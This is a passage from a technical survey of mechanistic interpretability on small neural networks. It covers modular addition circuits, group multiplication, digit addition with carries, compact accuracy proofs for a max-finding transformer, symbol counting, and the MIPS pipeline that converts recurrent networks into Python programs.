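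Zhong and colleagues had seen the same doubled frequencies as extra circles in the embedding, which they called accompanying pizzas, and judged that these hardly affected the final predictions. When they kept only one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. This agrees with Yip and colleagues' explanation, because removing the other circles also removes the correction.

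A construction from October 2026 shows how far a Clock-like formula can be from a Clock-like mechanism. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, build a network with one hidden layer and no attention by drawing two random angles, φ₁ and φ₂, for each neuron. The neuron's weights are

- cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number,
- cos(wb + φ₂) for the second number,
- cos(wc + φ₁ + φ₂) for each candidate answer.

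The neuron adds its two inputs, sets a negative total to zero and passes the result on. Averaged over the random angles, its contribution to candidate c is

(4/3π²) cos(w(a+b−c)), or about 0.135 for the right answer.

This has the Clock's form, with no overall factor that depends on a − b. Each neuron has such a factor, but the two angles are independent, so it differs from neuron to neuron and averages out. For any given pair of inputs, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

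The proof shows that random angles work in principle, but it requires enormous networks. At modulus 113, its bound on the chance of a wrong answer drops below 1 only at about nine billion neurons if they all share one frequency. By the same argument, about 90,000 are enough if the neurons are spread equally over the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' network. Trained networks can be far smaller, and Wang and colleagues used 2,000 neurons at this modulus. In the neurons that developed a clear frequency, the two input angles added up to the output angle, as they do by design in the construction.

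### A recurrent network that uses waves

Waves also appear in recurrent networks, which have neither attention nor a separate MLP between input and output. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network to read a, b and an equals sign in sequence and output a + b modulo 113. The network has a hidden state of 256 numbers and was trained on 30% of the pairs.

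Six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated the network's embedding, all three hidden states and the output weights. Rangamani then took the parts of the final hidden state that the output weights read and fitted each to a combination of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), with relative errors between 0.003 and 0.017. A plain Pizza factor in a − b would have left errors more than ten times as large, so the final state holds nearly pure waves in a + b.

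Removing any single frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing more of them in turn had a growing effect:

| Frequencies removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 47 and 29 | 100% |
| 47, 29 and 54 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54 and 6 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 and 15 | 6.2% |
| All six | 0.885% (chance) |

The network therefore depends on these waves but has more of them than it needs. The fits show what the hidden state contains after the network has read both numbers. They do not explain how the recurrent step, which applies tanh to a weighted sum, turns separate waves for a and b into a wave for a + b, so Rangamani goes beyond the evidence in calling the result a complete description of how the network adds. Yip and colleagues filled the same kind of gap for the MLP.

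### A shared algorithm based on remainders

By 2024, researchers had described Clocks, Pizzas, mixtures of the two, and simple MLPs that use every frequency. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that these are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

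The ordinary Chinese remainder theorem splits one large remainder problem into smaller ones. Since 91 = 7 × 13, the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 determine a number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainders 3 and 10. Numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to use. The researchers propose that each frequency instead picks out an approximate coset, a set of numbers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. At frequency 14, for example, the nearest neighbours of a number c are c + 8 and c − 8, followed by c + 16 and c − 16. A neuron that responds to a stretch of this circle narrows the answer down to such a set. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer lies near the middle of the selected set at every frequency.

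This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that a network can separate the right answer from all the others using a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of putting the right answer's score more than 0.4 above every other answer's, where each frequency contributes at most 1. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus for Clocks, Pizzas and MLPs.

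They also replaced the neurons of MLPs up to four layers deep with simple waves in a and b, and accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. In deeper transformers, simple waves were enough only in the first layer. Later layers also contained waves in a + b.

The researchers initially expected networks to use the exact theorem when the modulus has factors. At modulus 66, the networks did prefer frequencies that match its factors, but they often learned only one of these alongside others that match none. One-layer MLPs without a trained embedding use every available frequency, and the researchers don't know why adding an embedding or a second layer cuts this to a handful.

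The bigger limitation is that the notion of an approximate coset is very loose. Any wave is positive on some connected stretch of its circle, so neurons that carry single waves almost automatically respond to approximate cosets. The account covers both the Clock and the Pizza because it leaves out how the network combines a and b, which is where the two algorithms differ. It therefore can't predict, for instance, which pairs of numbers will have low scores. It describes what these networks have in common, but a programmer working from it would still have to choose between several different functions.

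### Other groups

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. When several elements are combined in order, the placement of brackets does not affect the result. One element leaves every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 permutations, or reorderings, of five objects also form a group, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other.

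Chughtai and colleagues proposed that their matrix description of the Clock holds for every finite group, with the rotations replaced by other matrices that multiply the way the group's elements combine. Such a set of matrices is called a representation. The MLP multiplies the matrices for a and b, and each candidate's score is again a trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Their main example is a network with one hidden layer that combines permutations of five objects. It used two representations. The sign representation assigns a permutation 1 if an even number of swaps produces it and −1 if an odd number does. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4×4 matrix whose trace is one less than the number of objects the permutation leaves in place.

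The standard and sign representations work well together. Under the standard representation, the right answer scores 4, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 2 because it still agrees on three objects. The sign representation helps separate these closest candidates from the right answer, giving them −1 and the right answer 1.

The evidence looks much like that for the Clock. The traces of the two representations account for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and using only this part of the logits lowers the loss by 70%. The embeddings consist almost entirely of entries of the two kinds of matrix. Removing the entries of the standard matrix for the combined element ab from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, above the 4.79 of a uniform guess. Networks trained on seven groups gave similar results, though the representations they used varied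 between training runs.

The multiplication is again the weakest part. In the 119 neurons devoted to the standard representation, the matrix for ab accounts for only 11.3% of the variation in activation. Most of the rest depends on a alone or b alone, and 12.1% fits none of the three. The researchers explicitly calculate how neurons multiply 1×1 matrices, but for 4×4 matrices the evidence is that entries of the product can be found in the activations.

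### Cosets instead of matrices

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied permutation networks trained in the same way. According to McCracken and colleagues, the study found circuits built on cosets but no general procedure for matrix multiplication, which contradicts the claim that all these networks work by representations.

In the group of permutations of five objects, a coset can be a set such as the 24 permutations that send object 1 to place 3. A network could use such sets to combine two permutations without multiplying matrices. Suppose ab means doing b and then a. Then ab sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when b sends object 1 to the place that a sends on to place 5. To check whether these two places match, the embedding can assign a different number to each of the five places, and a pair of neurons can compute the absolute difference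 between the two numbers, which is zero only for a match. The output weights subtract this difference from the score of every candidate that sends object 1 to place 5. After the same check for every object and place, the correct answer is the only candidate whose score has not been reduced.

This procedure can still produce the formula that Chughtai and colleagues found. With many such neurons, each assigning different random numbers to the places, a candidate's total penalty depends only on how many objects it sends to the wrong place. The trace of the standard representation depends on the same number, since it equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. The embeddings would also look right, because any number assigned to the place where b sends object 1 is a combination of entries of b's standard matrix and a constant. Removing the matrix for ab from the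 activations would do similar damage, since the information about matching places lies in those directions.

A formula can therefore fit the logits and the embeddings, and pass ablation tests, but still be wrong about how the network computes the logits from the embeddings. The two accounts differ about individual neurons. In a coset circuit like this one, b's contribution to a neuron takes at most five values over all 120 permutations, one for each place, while a general mixture of matrix entries would take many more. A fit to the whole layer can easily miss this difference.

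Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, tested the accounts by turning them into accuracy proofs like those Gross and colleagues had written for simpler networks. They could not derive a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. They then found that combining one input with another group element rearranges the network's scores in approximately the corresponding way. A proof that also used this regularity took about a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on permutations of five objects. The remaining networks may work differently, or the proof may be too loose to cover them.

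## Digit addition, maximum and symbol counting, worked out by hand

A transformer that adds 54321 and 77779 digit by digit has to carry, unlike one that does modular addition with each number as a single symbol. It writes the highest digit of the answer first, although that digit can depend on a carry that starts at the rightmost digit.

### Five-digit addition in one layer

*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. Its training data covered fewer than two million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it could not have memorised the answers.

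Correct addition depends on three facts about each column: the sum of its two digits modulo 10, whether the digits sum to 10 or more and so send a carry to the left, and whether they sum to exactly 9. A column that sums to 9 produces no carry itself but passes on any carry from the right.

The network does no useful work until it reaches the equals sign. From there it computes one answer digit at each position, immediately before writing it. For a digit in the middle of the answer, such as the thousands, the three heads read three neighbouring columns:

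- One head reads the thousands column and supplies the sum modulo 10.
- One reads the hundreds column and supplies whether it carries, makes 9 or does neither.
- One reads the tens column and supplies whether it carries.

This gives 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez believe the MLP stores the right digit for each, but they did not test this.

They did test the rest by ablation. Removing the heads' output at one position usually made only the next answer digit wrong. Replacing one particular head's output with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the others raised it only to 0.08. One head therefore supplies the digit sums, but the paper is inconsistent about which. It is the third head in the main text, but an appendix table that numbers the heads from 0 to 2 lists the large effect under head 1.

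The network can add 45 and 55, where the carry from the units passes through one column that makes 9. It is unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two, because the heads attend only as far as the tens when computing the thousands digit, and this carry starts in the units. The researchers later trained a similar one-layer network, which got 12,621 of a million sums wrong, about 1.3%.

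Quirke and Barez also published the procedure as pseudocode, which has the same flaw but does not always make the same errors as the network. For 555 + 446 = 1001, the pseudocode gives 0001, but the later work reports that the one-layer network answered 0901. The paper does not report how often the pseudocode and the network agree. The pseudocode also returns only as many digits as the inputs have, so it drops the first digit of 54321 + 77779 = 132100. Quirke and Barez acknowledge that they did not work out how the network computes the first two answer digits.

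### Carries that cross many columns

Adding a second layer removed the one-layer network's errors, but adding heads or training on more sums with long carries did not. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 networks, nearly all with two or three layers, on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Twenty-nine of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions.

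The algorithm they recovered gives each column a carry with three possible values. It is 0 if the digits make 8 or less, 1 if they make 10 or more, and U, for uncertain, if they make 9. The units column has nothing to its right, so a 9 there counts as 0. To find the carry that leaves a column, the algorithm takes the column's own value unless it is U, in which case it takes the value of the next column to the right, and so on until it reaches a 0 or a 1. In the sum 55555 + 44448, only the units column settles anything:

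| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 8 |
| Sum modulo 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Column's own carry | U | U | U | U | 1 |
| Carry after resolving U | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer digit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The carry out of the ten thousands is the first digit of the answer, 100003. The one-layer procedure, applied to every digit, would give 099003, because its carry gets only as far as the hundreds. In Python, the three-valued algorithm is:

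```python
def add_digits(x, y):
    # x and y: lists of digits of equal length, highest digit first
    def carry_out(i):
        for a, b in zip(x[i:], y[i:]):
            if a + b != 9:
                return int(a + b >= 10)
        return 0

    answer = [carry_out(0)]
    for i in range(len(x)):
        answer.append((x[i] + y[i] + carry_out(i + 1)) % 10)
    return answer
```

The researchers ran their own Python version of the algorithm on a million sums without an error. An automated search then found a component for every required step, in a workable order, in all 27 of the accurate networks that can add. In four networks, the researchers also swapped activations between sums. When they changed just the carry that decides a particular answer digit, only that digit changed.

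They then tested whether the components they had found were enough for addition. In a five-digit network, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the others with their averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy on addition, but it retained none when they kept 48 random components instead. When they replaced the other components with values from other sums instead of averages, the network retained only 62%, so those components still matter somewhat.

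The algorithm describes well which quantities the networks combine, but it is less exact about where and when they do so. It resolves every carry by the equals sign, whereas in the networks the resolved carry appears two or three positions later, as they write the answer. A published step-by-step listing for one five-digit network also assigns some of the combining to first-layer heads. That can't be quite right, because first-layer attention reads only the raw digits and has no access to results computed at other positions.

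Subtraction works similarly, with borrows in place of carries. A column is uncertain when its two digits are equal. The final borrow gives the sign of the answer, which determines whether each column subtracts the second digit from the first or the reverse. Networks trained on both operations use many of the same components for each.

In these mixed networks, the list of components was incomplete. With only the listed components, a six-digit network kept about half its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative ones. The search ablated parts one at a time and missed the heads that deliver the borrow, because several do the same job and removing any one of them had little effect. Putting back about ten components restored at least 94% of the accuracy.

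The researchers don't claim that large language models add this way. They cite a 2025 analysis in which Claude 3.5 Haiku combined lookup tables with estimates of the answer's size.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues recovered a simpler mechanism in their networks that find the largest of four numbers, and used it to prove how accurate the networks are. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 parameters, and gives its answer at the last position in the list.

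Because the model has no MLP, its weight matrices can be multiplied together into two 64 × 64 tables that describe most of the computation. The attention table gives the score for each combination of the list's last number and a number the head might attend to. The output table gives how much attending to a number adds to each of the 64 logits.

The attention table is almost entirely one pattern. A singular value decomposition writes a table as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the largest pattern here is about 600 times the size of the next. The scores hardly depend on the last number, but rise by about 1.24 for each step up in the number attended to. Attention weights are exponential in the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it. For the list 12, 50, 49, 3, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 50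 and nearly all the rest to 49.

In each row of the output table, the largest entry is for the row's own number, and the other entries average about 22 lower, so the head copies the number it attends to. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6, but that matters only if all four numbers in the list are that small, which happens in about one list in 7,000.

In the hardest lists, the other three numbers are all one below the largest, which still gets 53% of the attention. A program using only these two rules would therefore be right on every list, so the rules don't explain the real networks' occasional mistakes.

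### From the two tables to a proof

The proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy works as follows.

1. It considers only lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other.
2. For each combination, it assumes the least favourable order.
3. It uses the precomputed tables to check whether the right answer still has the highest logit.
4. It counts a full list as correct only if every simplified list made from its numbers passes.

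Step 4 is valid because attention takes a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer whichever one of the smaller numbers fills the remaining places, it also gives the right answer for a mixture of them. The proof requires checking at most 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of numbers, with a few cases for each.

The saving grows with the length of the list. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks for other settings, including longer lists of numbers from 0 to 63:

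| Numbers in the list | Operations to run every list | Operations for the proof | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |

Running every list of 20 numbers is out of the question, but the proof takes less than two minutes.

Checking three numbers at once would make a proof too long, so shorter proofs find the worst case for each part of the network separately. These worst cases can be impossible in combination. Suppose one part helps the right answer least when the largest number is low, and another helps least when it is high. Combining their worst cases would assume that the largest number is both low and high. The researchers reduced this problem by moving one part's average effect into the calculation for the other before looking for worst cases. For four-number lists, this raised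 the guarantee from 35% to 70% with a proof of about the same length.

How well the explanation fit the network also affected the guarantee. Gross and colleagues compared proofs of equal length that treat the attention table as a single pattern. The proofs tended to give better guarantees for networks whose tables were closer to a single pattern.

### How small errors become large ones

The attention table is a product of four matrices, and the shortest proofs are designed partly to avoid multiplying them out. After removing the main patterns from each matrix, Gross and colleagues were left with four matrices that look like noise. The product of these four changes the difference between two attention scores by at most about 2. The scores of consecutive numbers differ by about 7, so the noise is harmless.

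A proof has to establish this without computing the product. One standard limit on the error is about 12 when applied to the finished product, but 47 when applied to the four matrices separately, because it then assumes that each matrix amplifies the worst output of the one before. Another limit, based on the overall size of each matrix, takes less computation but allows an error of about 2,700. That is more than the difference in score between 0 and 63, so a proof that used this limit couldn't guarantee anything.

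In practice, the errors mostly don't line up, but nobody has a short explanation why, and the researchers suspect that often none exists. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which is close to what ARC asks for.

*Evaluating Explanations* cites another application of compact proofs, by Jaburi and colleagues (2025), in addition to Wu and colleagues' work on group networks.

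### Two ways to count symbols

In the histogram task, a network receives a list of symbols and must output, for each position, how many times the symbol there occurs in the list. For A, B, D, D, B, B the answer is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) studied one-layer networks on this task, mostly with lists of ten symbols from an alphabet of 32. They found two strategies, which differ in whether attention or the MLP compares the symbols.

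In relation-based counting, attention compares each symbol with all the others. One version adds a marker at the start of the list that matches every symbol equally well. Copies of the current symbol also draw attention, so the marker's share falls as the number of copies rises. With the researchers' hand-set weights, the marker gets 26.0% of the attention from A in the example, 22.4% from each D and 19.6% from each B. One MLP neuron is enough to read this share, and the output weights convert it into a count.

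In inventory-based counting, attention can treat all symbols alike and average their vectors. The average then contains A, B and D in the proportions 1/6, 3/6 and 2/6. The network adds the current symbol's own vector, and the MLP has one neuron for each symbol in the alphabet. The neuron for symbol t computes

ReLU(t's share of the list + 1 if t is the current symbol − 1).

At a D, the neuron for D gives 2/6 + 1 − 1 = 2/6, and the neuron for B gives ReLU(3/6 − 1) = 0. Only the current symbol's neuron is active, and its value is that symbol's count divided by the length of the list.

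The width of the MLP therefore limits which strategy a network can use. If the symbols' vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are symbols, they can all be at right angles, and the requirements are:

| How the network mixes positions | MLP neurons needed | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | One per symbol | Inventory |
| Attention weights that sum to one | One per symbol | Inventory |
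| The same, with a start marker | One | Relation |
| Attention scores used directly as weights | One | Relation |

Weights that sum to one are a problem for relation-based counting without a marker, because averaging preserves any component that all the symbols' vectors share, whatever the counts are. Using the scores directly avoids this. In the researchers' construction for ten symbols from an alphabet of 32, each matching symbol contributes 35 to a shared direction and every other symbol contributes 34. The total is 341 plus the count, and the neuron subtracts 341, leaving the count.

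With fewer dimensions than symbols, some of the vectors must overlap, so the network partly counts one symbol as another. Trained networks with small embeddings tended to count too high. Counts are whole numbers, so a small error from overlap does not change the answer, and a wide MLP can tolerate more overlap. With direct scores and a single neuron, the researchers' construction needs at least 30 dimensions for the 32 symbols, but with 32 neurons they built one that works with 12. Weights that sum to one also help, because large differences between scores can push the weight of non-matching symbols close to zero.

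Behrens and colleagues released several of their constructions as PyTorch models and proved that they count without error. The proofs apply to weights the researchers chose, which the trained networks resemble only roughly. In one 99.9% accurate trained network with a start marker, the marker's share of attention does track the count. When the researchers fed artificial mixtures of vectors into its MLP, the predicted count depended on that share and not on the other symbols present. But the network attends less to matching symbols than to different ones, which is the reverse of the construction.

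The same kind of test supported the inventory strategy in networks that have to use it, where the MLP's answer depended mainly on the amount of the current symbol in the mixture. A network with the right kind of attention and a wide MLP could use either strategy. The weights of such networks show some signs of both, and the researchers could not tell whether these networks use one strategy or a blend.

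## How the MIPS pipeline turns a recurrent network into Python

Researchers worked out by hand how small transformers add digits, find a maximum and count symbols. MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) automates this kind of analysis for recurrent networks. It trains a network on examples of a task, simplifies the weights, converts the hidden states into bits or whole numbers, and searches for formulas that describe how these change from step to step. It then puts the formulas into a Python program. Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it produced correct programs for 32.

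### Finite state machines from recurrent networks

In a precursor to this method, researchers extract finite state machines from networks, and they have to decide which of a network's continuous hidden states count as the same state.

In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided each dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals and treated each resulting box as a state. They demonstrated this on networks with eight hidden dimensions. Two intervals per dimension give 256 possible boxes for eight dimensions, but more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. Other researchers grouped the hidden states with a clustering algorithm and often had to choose the number of clusters in advance. Neither method can detect during extraction that the division is too coarse.

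Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, solve this by consulting the network as they go. They use L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, which builds a finite state machine from the answers to two kinds of question:

- Does the network accept or reject this sequence?
- Does this proposed machine agree with the network on every sequence, and if not, on which sequence do they differ?

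Running the network shows whether it accepts a given sequence. There is probably no practical way to check exactly whether a proposed machine matches the network on every sequence, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed machine with a second, rougher one. They build the rougher machine by dividing the space of hidden states into regions, starting with a single region that covers everything. When the two machines disagree about a sequence, the researchers run the network on it. If the proposed machine was wrong, L* uses the sequence as a counterexample to build a better machine. If the rougher machine was wrong, they split one of its regions in two and compare again.

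Every state in the final machine exists because some actual input required it. The method doesn't guarantee that the machine matches the network, since both machines could be wrong in the same way. For some networks the process takes too long, so the researchers stop it at a time or size limit.

Weiss and colleagues found counterexamples for some networks that had 100% accuracy on their training and test data, which showed that these networks had not learned the intended rule. MIPS could miss the same problem, because it accepts any network with a perfect score on test data.

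Listing every state of a finite state machine is impractical for many tasks. A machine needs ten billion states to store five whole numbers between 0 and 99, while a program needs five variables. MIPS therefore tries to split the hidden state into separate variables and find a formula for each.

### Why hidden states become discrete

Training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly reward discrete states, so it is not obvious why a network should have them. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) studied this using the streaming parity task, in which a network reads a string of bits and reports whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A machine with two states solves the task by switching state at every 1. The researchers trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units on all strings of up to ten bits, and it then answered correctly on strings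 of up to 10,000 bits.

A state machine was extracted from the network at every stage of training. At first the machine grew into a tree, with a separate state for each string in the training data. Around the time the training loss reached zero, states began to merge. Once the machine had become finite, the network was suddenly correct on strings of all lengths.

The proposed explanation is that the network is continuous, so nearby hidden states give similar outputs. If two strings lead to nearby hidden states and should produce the same output, but only one does, moving the wrong state towards the right one improves its output. Training can therefore reduce the loss by pulling the two states together, sometimes until they coincide. The network then treats the two strings identically, whatever symbols follow.

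van Rossem and Saxe turned this into equations for the distance between two states and solved them. According to the solution, two states merge if they require the same output after every possible continuation and if

C < N · G^(n−m).

Here m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and N is the number of continuations in the training data. G is the factor by which each step of the untrained network shrinks distances between states, and C is an unknown constant that depends on the network's design. Since G is below 1, the right-hand side grows with m, so states that follow long strings should merge first. Merging should also require enough data and small initial weights.

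The experiments are consistent with the first condition, since all 103,460 pairs of states that merged required the same outputs from then on. The second condition implies that states reached by short strings may never merge, even when the task doesn't require them to be separate, so an extracted machine can contain redundant states.

The theory assumes a network flexible enough to move its hidden states almost freely, but MIPS looks for networks with hardly any flexibility. Its parity network has one hidden number and two neurons in the update. States may still merge in networks this small, but the experiments with 100 units don't show that they do. Merging also cannot produce a finite machine when the task needs unlimited states, as keeping a running total does.

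### The search for the smallest network

MIPS first chooses the size of the network, which is described by five numbers: the dimension of the hidden state, and the width and depth of each of the two MLPs. One MLP, f, updates the hidden state, and the other, g, computes the output. The limits that Michaud and colleagues set on these numbers allow 75,497,472 combinations.

MIPS ranks networks by simplicity. A shallower output MLP counts most, followed by a shallower update MLP, a smaller hidden state, and finally narrower layers. The "smallest" network therefore doesn't necessarily have the fewest parameters. For example, a network with 100 hidden numbers and a linear update ranks ahead of one with a single hidden number and a nonlinear update.

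The search trains five networks of a given size from different random weights. If none is perfect on a test batch of 65,536 examples, it tries a larger size. After the first success, it uses binary search to look for the smallest size that works. For binary addition, it arrived at a network with two hidden numbers, an update with four neurons, and a linear output, about 30 parameters in total.

The procedure is designed to favor simple networks, which makes the later steps easier because a network with two hidden numbers has little room for anything besides the algorithm. The results are therefore evidence about networks selected for simplicity, and a larger network trained on the same task might well be harder to convert.

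A network can have perfect test accuracy and still make occasional errors. If it gets one example in 100,000 wrong, it has about an even chance of getting through a batch of 65,536 without an error. Accuracy also doesn't measure how far the outputs are from the correct values before rounding. For bitwise OR, which outputs 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, the search settled on a linear network with a loss of 0.0303. A linear network has exactly this loss if it outputs 0.25 when both bits are 0, 0.75 when one is 1, and 1.25 when both are. Each of these outputs is off by 0.25, but rounding gives the correct answers 0, 1 and 1.

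### Removing arbitrary coordinates

Replacing the hidden state h by h′ = Ah, with matching changes to the weights, leaves every output the same. This works even for a nonlinear update, because an MLP begins and ends with a linear layer that can absorb the change. MIPS uses this freedom to look for coordinates in which the weights are simple. In the linear case, where the update is Wh + Vx + b, it applies five steps that Michaud and colleagues call normalizers:

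1. **Whitening** rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions and are uncorrelated. The next step undoes this, but its calculations are more reliable on rescaled numbers.
2. **Jordan normal form** chooses A so that the new matrix AWA⁻¹ is as close to diagonal as possible. With a diagonal matrix, each hidden number would depend only on its own previous value. Some matrices can't take this form, and the Jordan form then has 1s just above the diagonal.
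3. **Toeplitz** uses the freedom that remains. Certain further changes of coordinates, by matrices whose entries are constant along each diagonal, leave W as it is but alter V, which feeds in the new item. MIPS picks the one that makes V simplest, ideally with the new item entering at a single place.
4. **De-bias** removes unnecessary constants. If W sends some direction of the hidden state to zero, then a constant added in that direction has no effect on later steps, and MIPS moves it into the output formula.
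5. **Quantization** rounds the weights that are now almost whole numbers.

The 1s above the diagonal are how a linear network remembers the past. With two hidden numbers, the simplest case is

W = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and V = [0, 1].

The first hidden number takes the old value of the second, and the second takes the new item x. The state always holds the previous item and the current one, so adding the two hidden numbers gives the sum of the last two items.

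Training never produces these values exactly, and the Jordan form is extremely sensitive to small errors. If the 0 in the lower left corner of W becomes 0.0001, the Jordan form becomes diagonal, with entries 0.01 and −0.01. A program based on it would describe two rapidly fading quantities, which would hide the simple memory. MIPS therefore treats such deviations as zero, with a large tolerance of 0.7. For a nonlinear update, MIPS calculates W as if the ReLU steps were absent, so the new coordinates are still valid but may not be simple.

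### The sum of the last five numbers, before and after

For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS produced a working program both with and without the normalizers. In each program, the five variables a to e change simultaneously, and x is the new number:

| | Without normalizers | With normalizers |
|---|---|---|
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
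| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

On the right, each number enters at a and moves along one place per step until it drops out after e. On the left, the same information is spread over all the variables. One way to compare them is to feed both programs a single 1 followed by zeros:

| Input | a to e without normalizers | a to e with normalizers | Output |
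|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | |
| 1 | 198, −10, −3, 482, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 197, −9, −2, 482, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 197, −10, −2, 482, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 198, −10, −2, 482, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 198, −10, −2, 482, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both programs output 1 five times and then 0. The starting values on the left are the ones that don't change while the input is 0. An appendix gives the untidied program different starting values, 198, −10, −2, 482 and 1, which are the second-to-last row of the table. The outputs are the same, because the leftover 1 disappears at the next step.

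In the preprint, Michaud and colleagues explain that in this case the Jordan form normalizer simplified the updates, the Toeplitz and de-bias normalizers reduced the number of places where x appears and the number of terms in the output, and the quantization normalizer made all the variables whole numbers. On some tasks, whether MIPS found a correct program depended on the normalizers.

### Reading hidden states as whole numbers

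In tasks with whole numbers, the hidden states often form a lattice, a regular grid that may be stretched, slanted and shifted. MIPS must determine which whole numbers each point represents, although the training examples usually produce only some of the grid's points.

Michaud and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with hidden states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The grid's spacing must divide all of these, so MIPS computes their greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm, which divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. Dividing 3.0 by 1.5 leaves nothing, so the spacing is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 from the first point gives an offset of 0.2, and the hidden states are

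1.5k + 0.2, for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS can now replace each hidden state with its value of k. The point for k = 3, at 4.7, is missing only because no example produced that hidden state.

Noise in real hidden states can make Euclid's algorithm return the wrong spacing. If the middle gap were 3.02, dividing by 1.5 would leave 0.02, and the algorithm would continue and return a spacing of 0.02. MIPS therefore treats small remainders as zero. The right tolerance depends on the network, so MIPS tries values from 0.001 to 1 and keeps the lattice with the shortest description. The description gets longer if the lattice is too fine, because the whole numbers are larger, or too coarse, because the leftover errors are larger.

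When there are two hidden numbers, MIPS finds the grid's smallest cell by comparing areas. Any two steps between grid points span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of that cell's area. For example, the steps (2, 0) and (3, 0), each paired with (0, 1), span areas of 2 and 3, whose greatest common divisor is 1. Euclid's algorithm subtracts 2 from 3 to get 1, and the same subtraction on the steps, (3, 0) − (2, 0), gives (1, 0), which spans the smallest cell together with (0, 1). In higher dimensions, MIPS uses volumes instead of areas.

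If the update is linear, MIPS can skip this search. An item x that entered the network j steps ago contributes WʲVx to the hidden state. Since x is a whole number, the vectors V, WV, W²V and so on are the steps of the grid. In a network that adds the last two numbers, V and WV are the two steps, and the later vectors are almost zero.

The last step is symbolic regression, which searches for formulas that reproduce the resulting table of updates and outputs. MIPS first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients. If that fails, it tries all formulas of up to six symbols, made from the variables, constants and operations such as addition, multiplication, remainder and absolute value. It accepts a formula that is right on 100 data points. For a running total modulo 3, this search found `(b+a)%3`. If it finds nothing in the available time, MIPS inserts the formula `a`, so the program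 still runs but gives wrong answers. MIPS can't recover an algorithm that needs a longer formula, even if the hidden states represent it clearly.

### Binary addition from four clusters

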